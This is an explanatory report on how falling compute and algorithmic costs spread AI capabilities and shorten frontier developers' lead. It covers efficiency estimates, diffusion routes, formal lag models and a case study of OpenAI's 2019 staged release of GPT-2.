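# How dangerous AI capabilities spread as costs fall, and how much warning the leading developers gain

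## Why a given AI capability gets cheaper, and what counts as a lead

Giving an AI system any particular ability costs less each year. What only a few rich companies can build today, smaller companies can build a few years later, followed by universities and individuals. This is mostly good, but some abilities can do serious harm. For those, the time between the first developer discovering the ability and everyone else getting access to it is the time governments, companies and the public have to prepare. Its length depends on how fast costs fall, how the ability spreads (cheaper training is only one of several ways), and which two dates are used to measure it.

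### Models, compute and dual-use capability

A large language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. In base training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each round of errors. In post-training, the developer trains this base model further, for example on programming or mathematics tasks with checkable answers. Running the finished model means computing its output for a given input.

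Training and running an AI model both use compute, meaning both the computing operations and the hardware that performs them. Researchers count the operations in FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Training a model has a very large one-time cost, while running it has a small cost with every use.

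The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through a website or a programming interface, so it can refuse a request, shut an account or withdraw the model. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies already made.

A dual-use capability can be used for both protection and harm. The standard example is finding software flaws, which lets maintainers repair them and attackers write exploits, which are working attacks that use the flaws. Even the repairs can help attackers. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes an October 2026 test of the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

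### What makes training cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, define compute efficiency as how much AI performance a given sum spent on training compute buys. It depends on how many operations the money buys, which varies with the chips on sale, and on how much performance those operations produce, which varies with the algorithms. When compute efficiency rises, an old result costs less (the access effect) and an old budget buys a better result (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders move ahead too.

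Their opening example comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test image-recognition programs. Training a program to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Most of the saving came from better algorithms. Between 2012 and 2022, they halved the compute needed for that score about every nine months, while the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Over four years, those rates compound to a 40-fold and a 4-fold saving, or 160-fold together, which is close to the 200-fold drop in price. The nine-month figure is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 4 to 25 months. Language models followed a similar path. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance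 for a tenth of the price.

Epoch AI combined sales and price data on 24 AI chips and found that since 2023 the average dollar spent has bought about 49% more computing performance each year (90% interval 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. The rate was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and Epoch values Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers. Outsiders cannot buy at that price, so a newcomer's dollar buys less performance than the average.

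### The uncertain part: algorithms and data

Software has improved faster than hardware, but nobody knows exactly how fast. Epoch AI's February 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The error bars on the published estimates it collects run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

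Individual estimates vary accordingly. The best-known one covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell a little under 3-fold a year, for base training alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Tadepalli pools four estimates, gives half the weight to one based on the cost of running models, and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures, all near 3 or 4. They support each other less than they seem to, because one concerns training, another concerns running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

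The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). In it, Aaron Scher measured how quickly followers can repeat what a leader has already done, which is the most relevant quantity here. Most researchers instead study how much algorithmic improvements help the leaders. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the result is possible, and they can train on the outputs of the model they are copying. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher drew a line through the successive models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

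The slopes behind those summaries ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, too wide a spread for a reliable method. A critic in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher reran the numbers without them and got an average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still apply, including that newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks and that reasoning models move part of the cost from training to running. Scher's forecast is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for one score implied about 13-fold over a year, which is fairly close to Scher's.

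Hobbyists have probably gained much less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest, while a company copying last year's best model still trains at a large scale and gets most of the benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small model and found that together they had reduced the compute it needed by less than 10-fold. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the earlier LSTM, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as performance rose. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they attribute 88% of the gains they can account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help mainly at large scale: the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI's review points out that this is a long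 extrapolation, about five orders of magnitude. But Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found something similar in small experiments. Techniques that help at any scale gave up to 3.5-fold in combination, while techniques suited to large scale made small models worse.

Data and know-how matter as well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress common to all developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over that period. Yet the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Company-specific techniques explain much of the difference. Among the best-performing models, however, greater training compute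 explains 80–90% of performance differences. Catching up therefore gets cheaper mainly through better techniques, but leading still requires heavy spending, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. The 8,000-fold figure is little guide to abilities at today's frontier, since it concerns a score that models had already passed in January 2023.

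Uncertainty about how fast software improves makes a large difference to cost estimates. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If chips improve by 49% a year and software 3-fold a year, the same result costs about $5 million two years later, which a mid-sized company can afford. If software improves 10-fold a year, it costs about $450,000, which is within reach of a small research group. (Neither sum includes salaries or failed experiments.) *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold, argues that if rules apply only above a threshold of training compute, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and at some point dangerous training would fit on small clusters that nobody monitors.

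### Cheaper running

Someone who already has a model's weights needs only to run it, so the price of running it limits how widely people can use a capability once it has spread. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, though this compares whatever models were on sale at each date. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

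In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that prices fall more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Their estimate is the better guide because they priced whole benchmark runs. Newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question, so the price per answer can be high even when the price per token is low. They attribute about 3-fold a year to algorithms and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. Prices fell fastest at high scores. On one science benchmark, they fell 31-fold a year in the top score band and 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

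Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on a set of puzzles. A new ability can therefore be expensive at first, even for those with access to it, and become cheap soon after.

### How a capability reaches others

Falling training costs would spread capabilities even if every developer kept its models locked away. In practice there are quicker ways.

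| Route | What the newcomer gets | Compute the newcomer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training one's own model | The ability, under the newcomer's full control | A full training run |
| Published methods | Recipes that save operations | A smaller training run |
| Staff moves | Know-how that the old employer never published | A smaller training run |
| Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs | Much of the stronger model's ability | A much smaller training run, plus access to the stronger model |
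| Downloading open weights | The model itself, permanently | Enough to run it |
| Theft of weights | The model itself, permanently | Enough to run it |
| Paid access | Use of the model on the developer's terms | None beyond the price of each use |

The first four routes depend on how fast hardware and algorithms improve. That speed has little effect on when a model is released or stolen, and either event can give a competitor in a day a model that would have taken it a year to train. Cheap compute then affects only how many people can afford to run the copy.

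The relative importance of the routes changes over time. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They write that as developers published less, efficiency improvements came to spread mainly through employees changing companies. Groups can also combine routes. A customer with paid access can collect outputs for distillation, and a group that downloads open weights can add its own post-training for a fraction of what the base model cost.

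### Which dates mark a lead

A lead is the distance between two dates, and people do not always pick the same two. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, speak of a "critical period" that starts in one passage when a big spender develops a capability and in another when the big spender discovers that it is harmful. Those moments can be months apart. At least six dates are worth keeping separate:

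1. **First internal model.** The developer has a model with the ability, perhaps without knowing it. Outsiders rarely learn this date.
2. **First test that finds the ability.** From here on the developer can warn others or hold the model back.
3. **Public disclosure.** Defenders who had no private warning can start work.
4. **General release.** Any customer can use the model, subject to the developer's safeguards.
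5. **Comparable open-weight model.** No developer controls use any longer. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on a general index kept by Epoch AI.
6. **A version that runs on consumer hardware.** A private person can run it at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models fitting on a single gaming card, at under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before.

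Lead time runs from the second date until the capability is available outside frontier developers' control, usually on the fifth date. Theft can make that happen earlier without anyone announcing it. A software maintainer who gets no private warning can use only the part of the lead that remains after disclosure.

The dates need not fall in this order. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss a dangerous ability in testing, and that users, possibly malicious ones, may discover it only after the model is in wide use. The public then has no warning, however far ahead the developer was in training. The fifth and sixth dates also depend on what counts as comparable. Small open-weight models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, so a model can match an older frontier system's scores some time before it can do the same work in practice.

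## The model behind the warning period: why the biggest spenders should find dangers first

The expectation that society will get some warning of dangerous AI capabilities rests on a short economic argument. If performance depends on spending, and a dollar buys more performance every year, then the biggest spender reaches each new capability first and everyone else follows in order of budget. Pilz and colleagues formalize this argument for compute and credit many of the ideas to an earlier paper about training data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020).

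### From spending to performance

Tucker and colleagues found only partial support for the common intuition that companies with huge datasets would lose their advantage if AI systems needed less data to learn a task. They treated performance as a function *f*(*d*) of the amount of data *d*, and assumed that more data always helps but that each addition eventually helps less than the one before. A more efficient learning method then works as if everyone had more data, which produces both the access effect and the performance effect. Newcomers can enter the market, but the incumbents improve as well.

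Pilz and colleagues replaced data with money and split the path from money to performance into two steps:

- *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*). An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* operations, at a rate that depends on hardware.
- *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*). A budget of *b* operations produces performance *p*, at a rate that depends on algorithms.

Putting one inside the other gives *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)), which they shorten to *p* = *f*<sub>c</sub>(*i*). The function *f*<sub>c</sub> is compute efficiency.

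Hardware and algorithms both improve, so next year's *f*<sub>c</sub> gives a higher *p* than this year's for every *i*. This is the performance effect, and the access effect follows from it. If a certain level of performance costs $10 million today, the same sum will buy better performance next year. As long as performance rises smoothly with spending, some smaller sum will then buy exactly the old level.

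In this framework, performance means a direct measurement, such as a model's error rate on test data. A capability is a kind of real-world problem the model can solve. Performance rises gradually with compute, but a capability may appear suddenly and is harder to predict.

### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz and colleagues apply the formulas to three kinds of developer. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a big company that builds AI into its products, has a considerable budget but does not try to lead. A compute-limited actor is an individual, a small collaborative project or a university group. All three keep their spending constant, benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. "Capability X" appears in any model whose performance passes a certain level.

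At first, nobody can afford to reach that level. Efficiency gains then allow the large investor to train a model with X, followed by the secondary actor and later the individual, without any of them spending more. The large investor benefits from the same gains, so by the time X is common, its newest models are well past X and may have a further capability, Y, that nobody else can reach.

This continuing advantage helps defence, because a developer with a stronger model could find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. It helps less where attacking is inherently easier than defending. For example, Pilz and colleagues say that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Tucker and colleagues had already warned against assuming that wider access means more harm overall, since software makers and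 attackers both get the flaw-finding tools, and a lot depends on who adopts them faster.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous capabilities will appear first at a few large developers, so overseeing those developers covers the most severe risks, at least for a time.

The argument establishes who will have X first, but not who will notice it, and Pilz and colleagues themselves warn that a developer may miss X without rigorous testing. Any delay in finding X shortens the warning by the same amount. If the nearest follower is three years behind and the leader needs a year to find X, two years of warning remain, but if the follower is five months behind, a five-month delay leaves no warning at all.

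### How far behind the follower is

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the delay with a diagram but do not quantify it. The calculation below, which is not theirs, keeps their assumptions and adds the assumption that efficiency gains multiply what every dollar buys by the same factor *G* each year.

Say the follower spends *i* dollars on training and the leader spends *R* times as much. After *t* years, the follower's budget buys as much training as *i* × *G*<sup>*t*</sup> dollars buy today, and the leader's buys *R* times that. If X takes training worth *K* of today's dollars, then:

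- the leader reaches X at time *t*<sub>L</sub>, when *R* × *i* × *G*<sup>*t*<sub>L</sub></sup> = *K*;
- the follower reaches X at time *t*<sub>F</sub>, when *i* × *G*<sup>*t*<sub>F</sub></sup> = *K*.

Dividing one equation by the other removes *i* and *K* and leaves *G*<sup>(*t*<sub>F</sub> − *t*<sub>L</sub>)</sup> = *R*. The lag is therefore **ln *R* / ln *G*** years.

A reasonable value for *G* is 4. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses yearly factors of 1.4 for hardware and 2.8 for algorithms, which multiply to 3.9. With *G* = 4 and *R* = 100, the follower arrives 3.3 years after the leader.

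| Developer | Training budget | Arrives at X after the leader by | What the leader's budget buys by then, relative to what X takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | – | 1× |
| Secondary actor | $1 million | 3.3 years | 100× |
| Individual | $10,000 | 6.6 years | 10,000× |

The last column shows how far the leader has advanced. It always equals *R*, because the efficiency gains that bring the follower up to X multiply the leader's budget by the same amount.

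Since *K* drops out, the lag does not depend on how hard X is to reach. The leader's budget also has a weak effect on the lag. With *G* = 4, doubling it adds only half a year to the lead. The speed of efficiency gains matters more. A developer that spends 100 times as much as its rival is 6.6 years ahead with *G* = 2, but only two years ahead with *G* = 10.

### Real budgets do not fit the observed lags

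The formula can also be used to calculate the spending ratio from the lag. A lag of five months with *G* = 4 implies *R* = 4<sup>5/12</sup>, or about 1.8, so the leader would be spending less than twice as much as the follower. A five-month lag is realistic, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four.

Actual spending is far more unequal. According to a chart on the data-graphics site Voronoi, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, while Z.ai (Zhipu), the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, spent $0.18 billion and its Chinese rival MiniMax spent $0.14 billion. *R* is therefore about 23 for Z.ai and 29 for MiniMax, and the formula puts both more than two years behind. OpenAI's advantage is even larger. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of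 compute spending in 2026, while The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) puts Z.ai's entire research and development spending for the first half of the year at 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $310 million).

These ratios are rough. The numbers on Voronoi's chart appear to come from Epoch AI, which took Anthropic's figures from press reports of the company's projections for 2025. Research compute is also used for experiments and abandoned runs, so the budgets for the final training runs may be closer together. But only a very large error would bring 23 down to 1.8.

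Faster efficiency gains cannot close the gap either. Scher's central forecast is that software improves 20-fold a year for developers who are catching up. At that rate, *G* is about 30 once cheaper hardware is included, and a five-month lag implies *R* of about 4. Efficiency would have to rise about 1,800-fold a year for a follower with one twenty-third of the leader's budget to arrive in five months.

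The likelier explanation is that followers use published methods, hired staff and distillation, which is quicker than repeating the leader's work from scratch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported that others distilled their models, though Brookings considers distillation only part of the reason Chinese developers can nearly match American ones with less compute. Followers might also need fewer experiments, because the leader has already shown what works. Epoch AI looked for evidence of this by comparing the share of research compute that companies put into final training runs. MiniMax's high share fitted the idea but Z.ai's share did not, and a comparison of three companies is inconclusive.

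Greater skill could also make up for a smaller budget. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, at least with smaller models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Differences that large could cancel a 23-fold disadvantage in money, but the poorer developer may not be the more skilful one.

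So ln *R* / ln *G* is roughly the time a developer would need to catch up if it worked alone, with only better chips and commonly known algorithms. It is a poor forecast of when a well-informed rival will catch up.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Pilz and colleagues drop their simplifying assumptions one at a time in the second half of the paper. Most of the changes favour the leader. The big exception is dropping the assumption that developers have only the models they train themselves.

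**Constant spending.** Large developers have raised their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. In the formula, growth in the leader's budget lengthens the follower's wait for capabilities that come after X, but not for X itself, because only the leader's budget at the moment it reached X counts. If the leader quadruples its budget every year while the follower's stays constant, a capability that the leader reaches one year after X takes the follower 4.3 years instead of 3.3. Growth in the follower's budget shortens every wait. Z.ai's research and development spending rose 37% in the year to mid-2026, and if its compute budget keeps growing at that rate, its calculated lag behind Anthropic falls from 2.3 years to 1.8.

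Large developers can afford the best researchers, increasingly keep their discoveries to themselves, and in some cases design their own chips. Pilz and colleagues expect these advantages to widen the gap with smaller developers. They add that if AI models become good enough to speed up research, the leaders will have the best models and the most copies of them.

Researchers disagree about whether a widely known algorithm helps small training runs as much as large ones. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 2.8-fold figure, Ho and colleagues tested for a difference by letting the exponents that link model size and data to performance change over time. The fitted changes were tiny, so they left them out. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models themselves and concluded that larger runs benefit more. They put a decade of algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold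 for a run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold for the largest models. The 20-fold gain is also smaller than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives for hardware.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scale, and describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm does nothing for a developer that lacks the compute to use it. In that case, a small developer could catch up only through cheaper hardware. With hardware performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, closing a 100-fold gap would take 11.5 years. The real situation is probably much less extreme, but if Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, individuals and universities have to wait much longer than the table above suggests.

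**The calculation covers only AI models that developers train themselves.** If a model's weights are released or stolen, the lag falls to zero that day, whatever *R* and *G* are. Some paid services let customers partly retrain a model that they could not have afforded to train themselves. In these cases, the length of the warning depends on the company's decisions and security, and hardly at all on the cost of training.

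**No ceiling on performance.** Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. The limit can be technical, when the training data contain no more relevant information, or practical, when a voice-controlled device needs to recognise only a fixed set of commands. Once a leader reaches the ceiling, greater efficiency no longer improves its performance, but followers keep improving, so its advantage gradually disappears.

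Tucker and colleagues explain why an apparent ceiling on performance can mislead. Raising a success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the expected number of successes before the first failure from 99 to 999, even though the improvement looks trivial and the rate cannot exceed 100%. This expected number is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of doing a task correctly. If a cyberattack took 300 steps and allowed no mistakes, an AI system that got each step right 99% of the time would succeed in 5% of attempts, and one that got each step right 99.9% of the time would succeed in 74%.

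Sometimes a small increase in compute greatly improves what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. After such a jump, only the leading developer has the new capability for a while. Jumps also make it harder to warn others in advance, because tests on a slightly weaker model may show little sign of the capability.

**Most dangerous capabilities need a lot of compute.** Pilz and colleagues expect most of them, but not all, to appear first in large general-purpose models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, and similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Where a small budget is enough, almost anyone could develop a dangerous capability first, and the largest companies may be unable to give any warning.

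### The rival view: small models converge on large ones

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson start from nearly the same growth rates but reach a conclusion that sounds very different. They argue that companies that increase their spending exponentially will end up with little advantage over "meek" developers, whose budgets are small and fixed.

Their argument concerns loss, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute *C* rises, roughly as

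*L* = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

They then imagine two developers who each begin with $1,000. Hardware and algorithms multiply what both can do by 3.9 a year, and the leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year. If *g*<sub>h</sub>, *g*<sub>a</sub> and *g*<sub>i</sub> are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's investment, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is the compute both start with, the difference in loss after *t* years is

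1070 × [(*g*<sub>h</sub>*g*<sub>a</sub>)<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>]<sup>−0.155</sup> − 1070 × [(*g*<sub>h</sub>*g*<sub>a</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>]<sup>−0.155</sup>

Because both terms shrink towards zero, the difference between them eventually does too, but it grows first. With their numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer.

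When the researchers convert loss into scores on a widely used general knowledge test, the scores follow the same pattern. If a task needs several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer before it fades. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that are cheap to run had moved closer to the best ones, but when the researchers compared models by size, the gap looked constant or was widening. They call those data inconclusive.

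This contradicts Pilz and colleagues less than it seems to. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson measure how much better the leader is at a given moment, while a warning period is the time until someone else reaches the same level. In their scenario, that time keeps growing. The meek developer reaches the leader's year-ten loss about nine years later. The two models are close in loss only because loss is falling so slowly by then.

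The main disagreement is over whether a small difference in loss can mean a dangerous difference in ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson concede that it might. Very little of the text a model learns to predict involves elementary arithmetic, so a model can learn arithmetic with hardly any change in its average loss, and the same could be true of a dangerous skill. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to training methods that go beyond imitating human text, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A tiny advantage may also decide who wins a contest between opponents.

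The same group has since narrowed the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure that has an upper limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The gap can therefore close on one measure and persist on a closely related one. The success rate on one-hour programming tasks cannot exceed 100%, so small developers catch up. The length of the longest task a model can manage has no such limit, and there the leader can stay ahead for good. In chess, the gap has closed for the purpose of beating the world champion, which a cheap smartphone can now do, but programs with more compute may go on beating programs with less.

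Fogelson and colleagues suggest that many dangers have a threshold. Most of the harm becomes possible once a model can, for example, reliably reproduce a software vulnerability or guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, and further improvement adds little. Small developers will eventually cross such a threshold, so the leader's advantage is only temporary. Other dangers grow without an obvious limit as models improve at hitting many targets at once, attacking quickly and adapting to active defenders. The leader may keep its advantage in these areas indefinitely.

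Even where convergence happens, it may come late. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a developer with a fixed budget follows the frontier's path at about 55% of the frontier's speed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about two years after GPT-4, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. At 55% of the frontier's speed, a developer that had kept spending at GPT-4's level, which was already high, would have needed another 1.6 years to reach that level of performance.

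For dangers with a threshold, both views imply that the biggest spenders get there first and others follow. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson even describe a "governance window" in which large developers can gain experience with powerful models before everyone has them. But once convergence makes small developers' models nearly as good as the leader's, defenders can no longer rely on having a better model. The leader could still run many more copies of its model, as Pilz and colleagues point out, which helps with defensive work like searching large amounts of software for flaws.

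## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release and how soon others could copy it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. Over the next nine months it published larger and larger versions while outside groups studied them. Before it had finished, other people had built the model themselves. This was the first well-documented attempt by an AI developer to use its lead to gain time for preparation. It is also easy to check, because GPT-2 is now so cheap to match that hobbyists compete to do it in the fewest hours.

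### What OpenAI built and what it feared

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. GPT-2 set records on several standard language tests without training on them.

OpenAI was worried by GPT-2's ability to write. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that about half of the model's samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and fewer on technical ones. The model also repeated itself and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

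OpenAI expected that people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. People were already doing all of this, and the danger was that such models would make it much cheaper.

OpenAI therefore published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It acknowledged in the same announcement that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped that few organisations would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the implications. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

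### Nine months, four sizes

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only a further discussion in six months. It announced the plan for a staged release in May, when it also released a second, larger model.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Released or shared alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; private access to the two largest for partners |
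| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the findings so far; a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, and older writing uses those numbers.)

When OpenAI decided on the May release, it considered how easily each model size produced coherent text, whether anyone was misusing the versions already out, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would have achieved little.

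### What OpenAI and its partners learned

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result does not apply to a model running unattended.

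A later Cornell survey compared the model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model in November. The 774-million version had been public since August, so by this measure the final three months of delay held back little.

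Researchers at a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied deliberate misuse by training GPT-2 further on the writings of white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. The resulting models produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had.

Detecting GPT-2's output turned out to be hard. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell the full model's output from human-written web pages, and it caught about 95% of the generated text. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The standard is so high because false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 10 articles in a batch of 1,000 are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of articles of either kind, it catches nine or ten of the machine-written articles but also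 flags about 50 human-written ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would flag about one human-written article.

OpenAI also found that larger models' output was harder to classify, and that additional training on a different kind of text made detection less accurate. It published the detector anyway, acknowledging that this would help people evade it.

OpenAI saw people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but saw no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because spam written by GPT-2 would not necessarily have looked different from other spam.

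### Students catch up

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first person to announce a copy of the full-sized model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), posted in June, he estimated that the project had taken him 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600–800 of his own money. He had never used the transformer design or Google's AI chips before. The computing would have been expensive, but Google's research programme lent him a machine more powerful than OpenAI's for about a week, free of charge. Since OpenAI had published neither its code nor its data, he had to guess several settings and collect his own web pages.

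Leahy planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He dropped the plan before then because conversations with OpenAI and others had persuaded him that developers needed to practise restraint before a truly dangerous model arrived, even if GPT-2 was not one.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, went ahead and published a 1.5-billion-parameter model in late August. It performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues gave two reasons for releasing it. The first was that if two students with no experience in language modelling could build it, many others could too, and secrecy would not stop them. The second was that large language models were the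 best tools then available for recognising machine-written text, so defenders needed them too.

The Brown graduate students rebuilt OpenAI's collection of web pages from scratch, and their dataset stayed in use longer than their model. Four years later, other researchers were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

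Other groups replicated GPT-2 less visibly than these two projects. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Most limited what they released. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided against releasing a large version, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model, noting that this matched what others had made public.

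OpenAI therefore had a lead of about six months between its announcement and the Brown students' release, plus however long it had known about the model's abilities before February. By November, other developers had also released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release, so in those last months the delay served to demonstrate the process more than to prevent misuse.

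### From $43,000 to $40

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, calculated that training GPT-2 would have cost about $43,000 at 2019 rental prices. OpenAI used 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour. His figure is probably about right, since it is close to the Brown students' $50,000.

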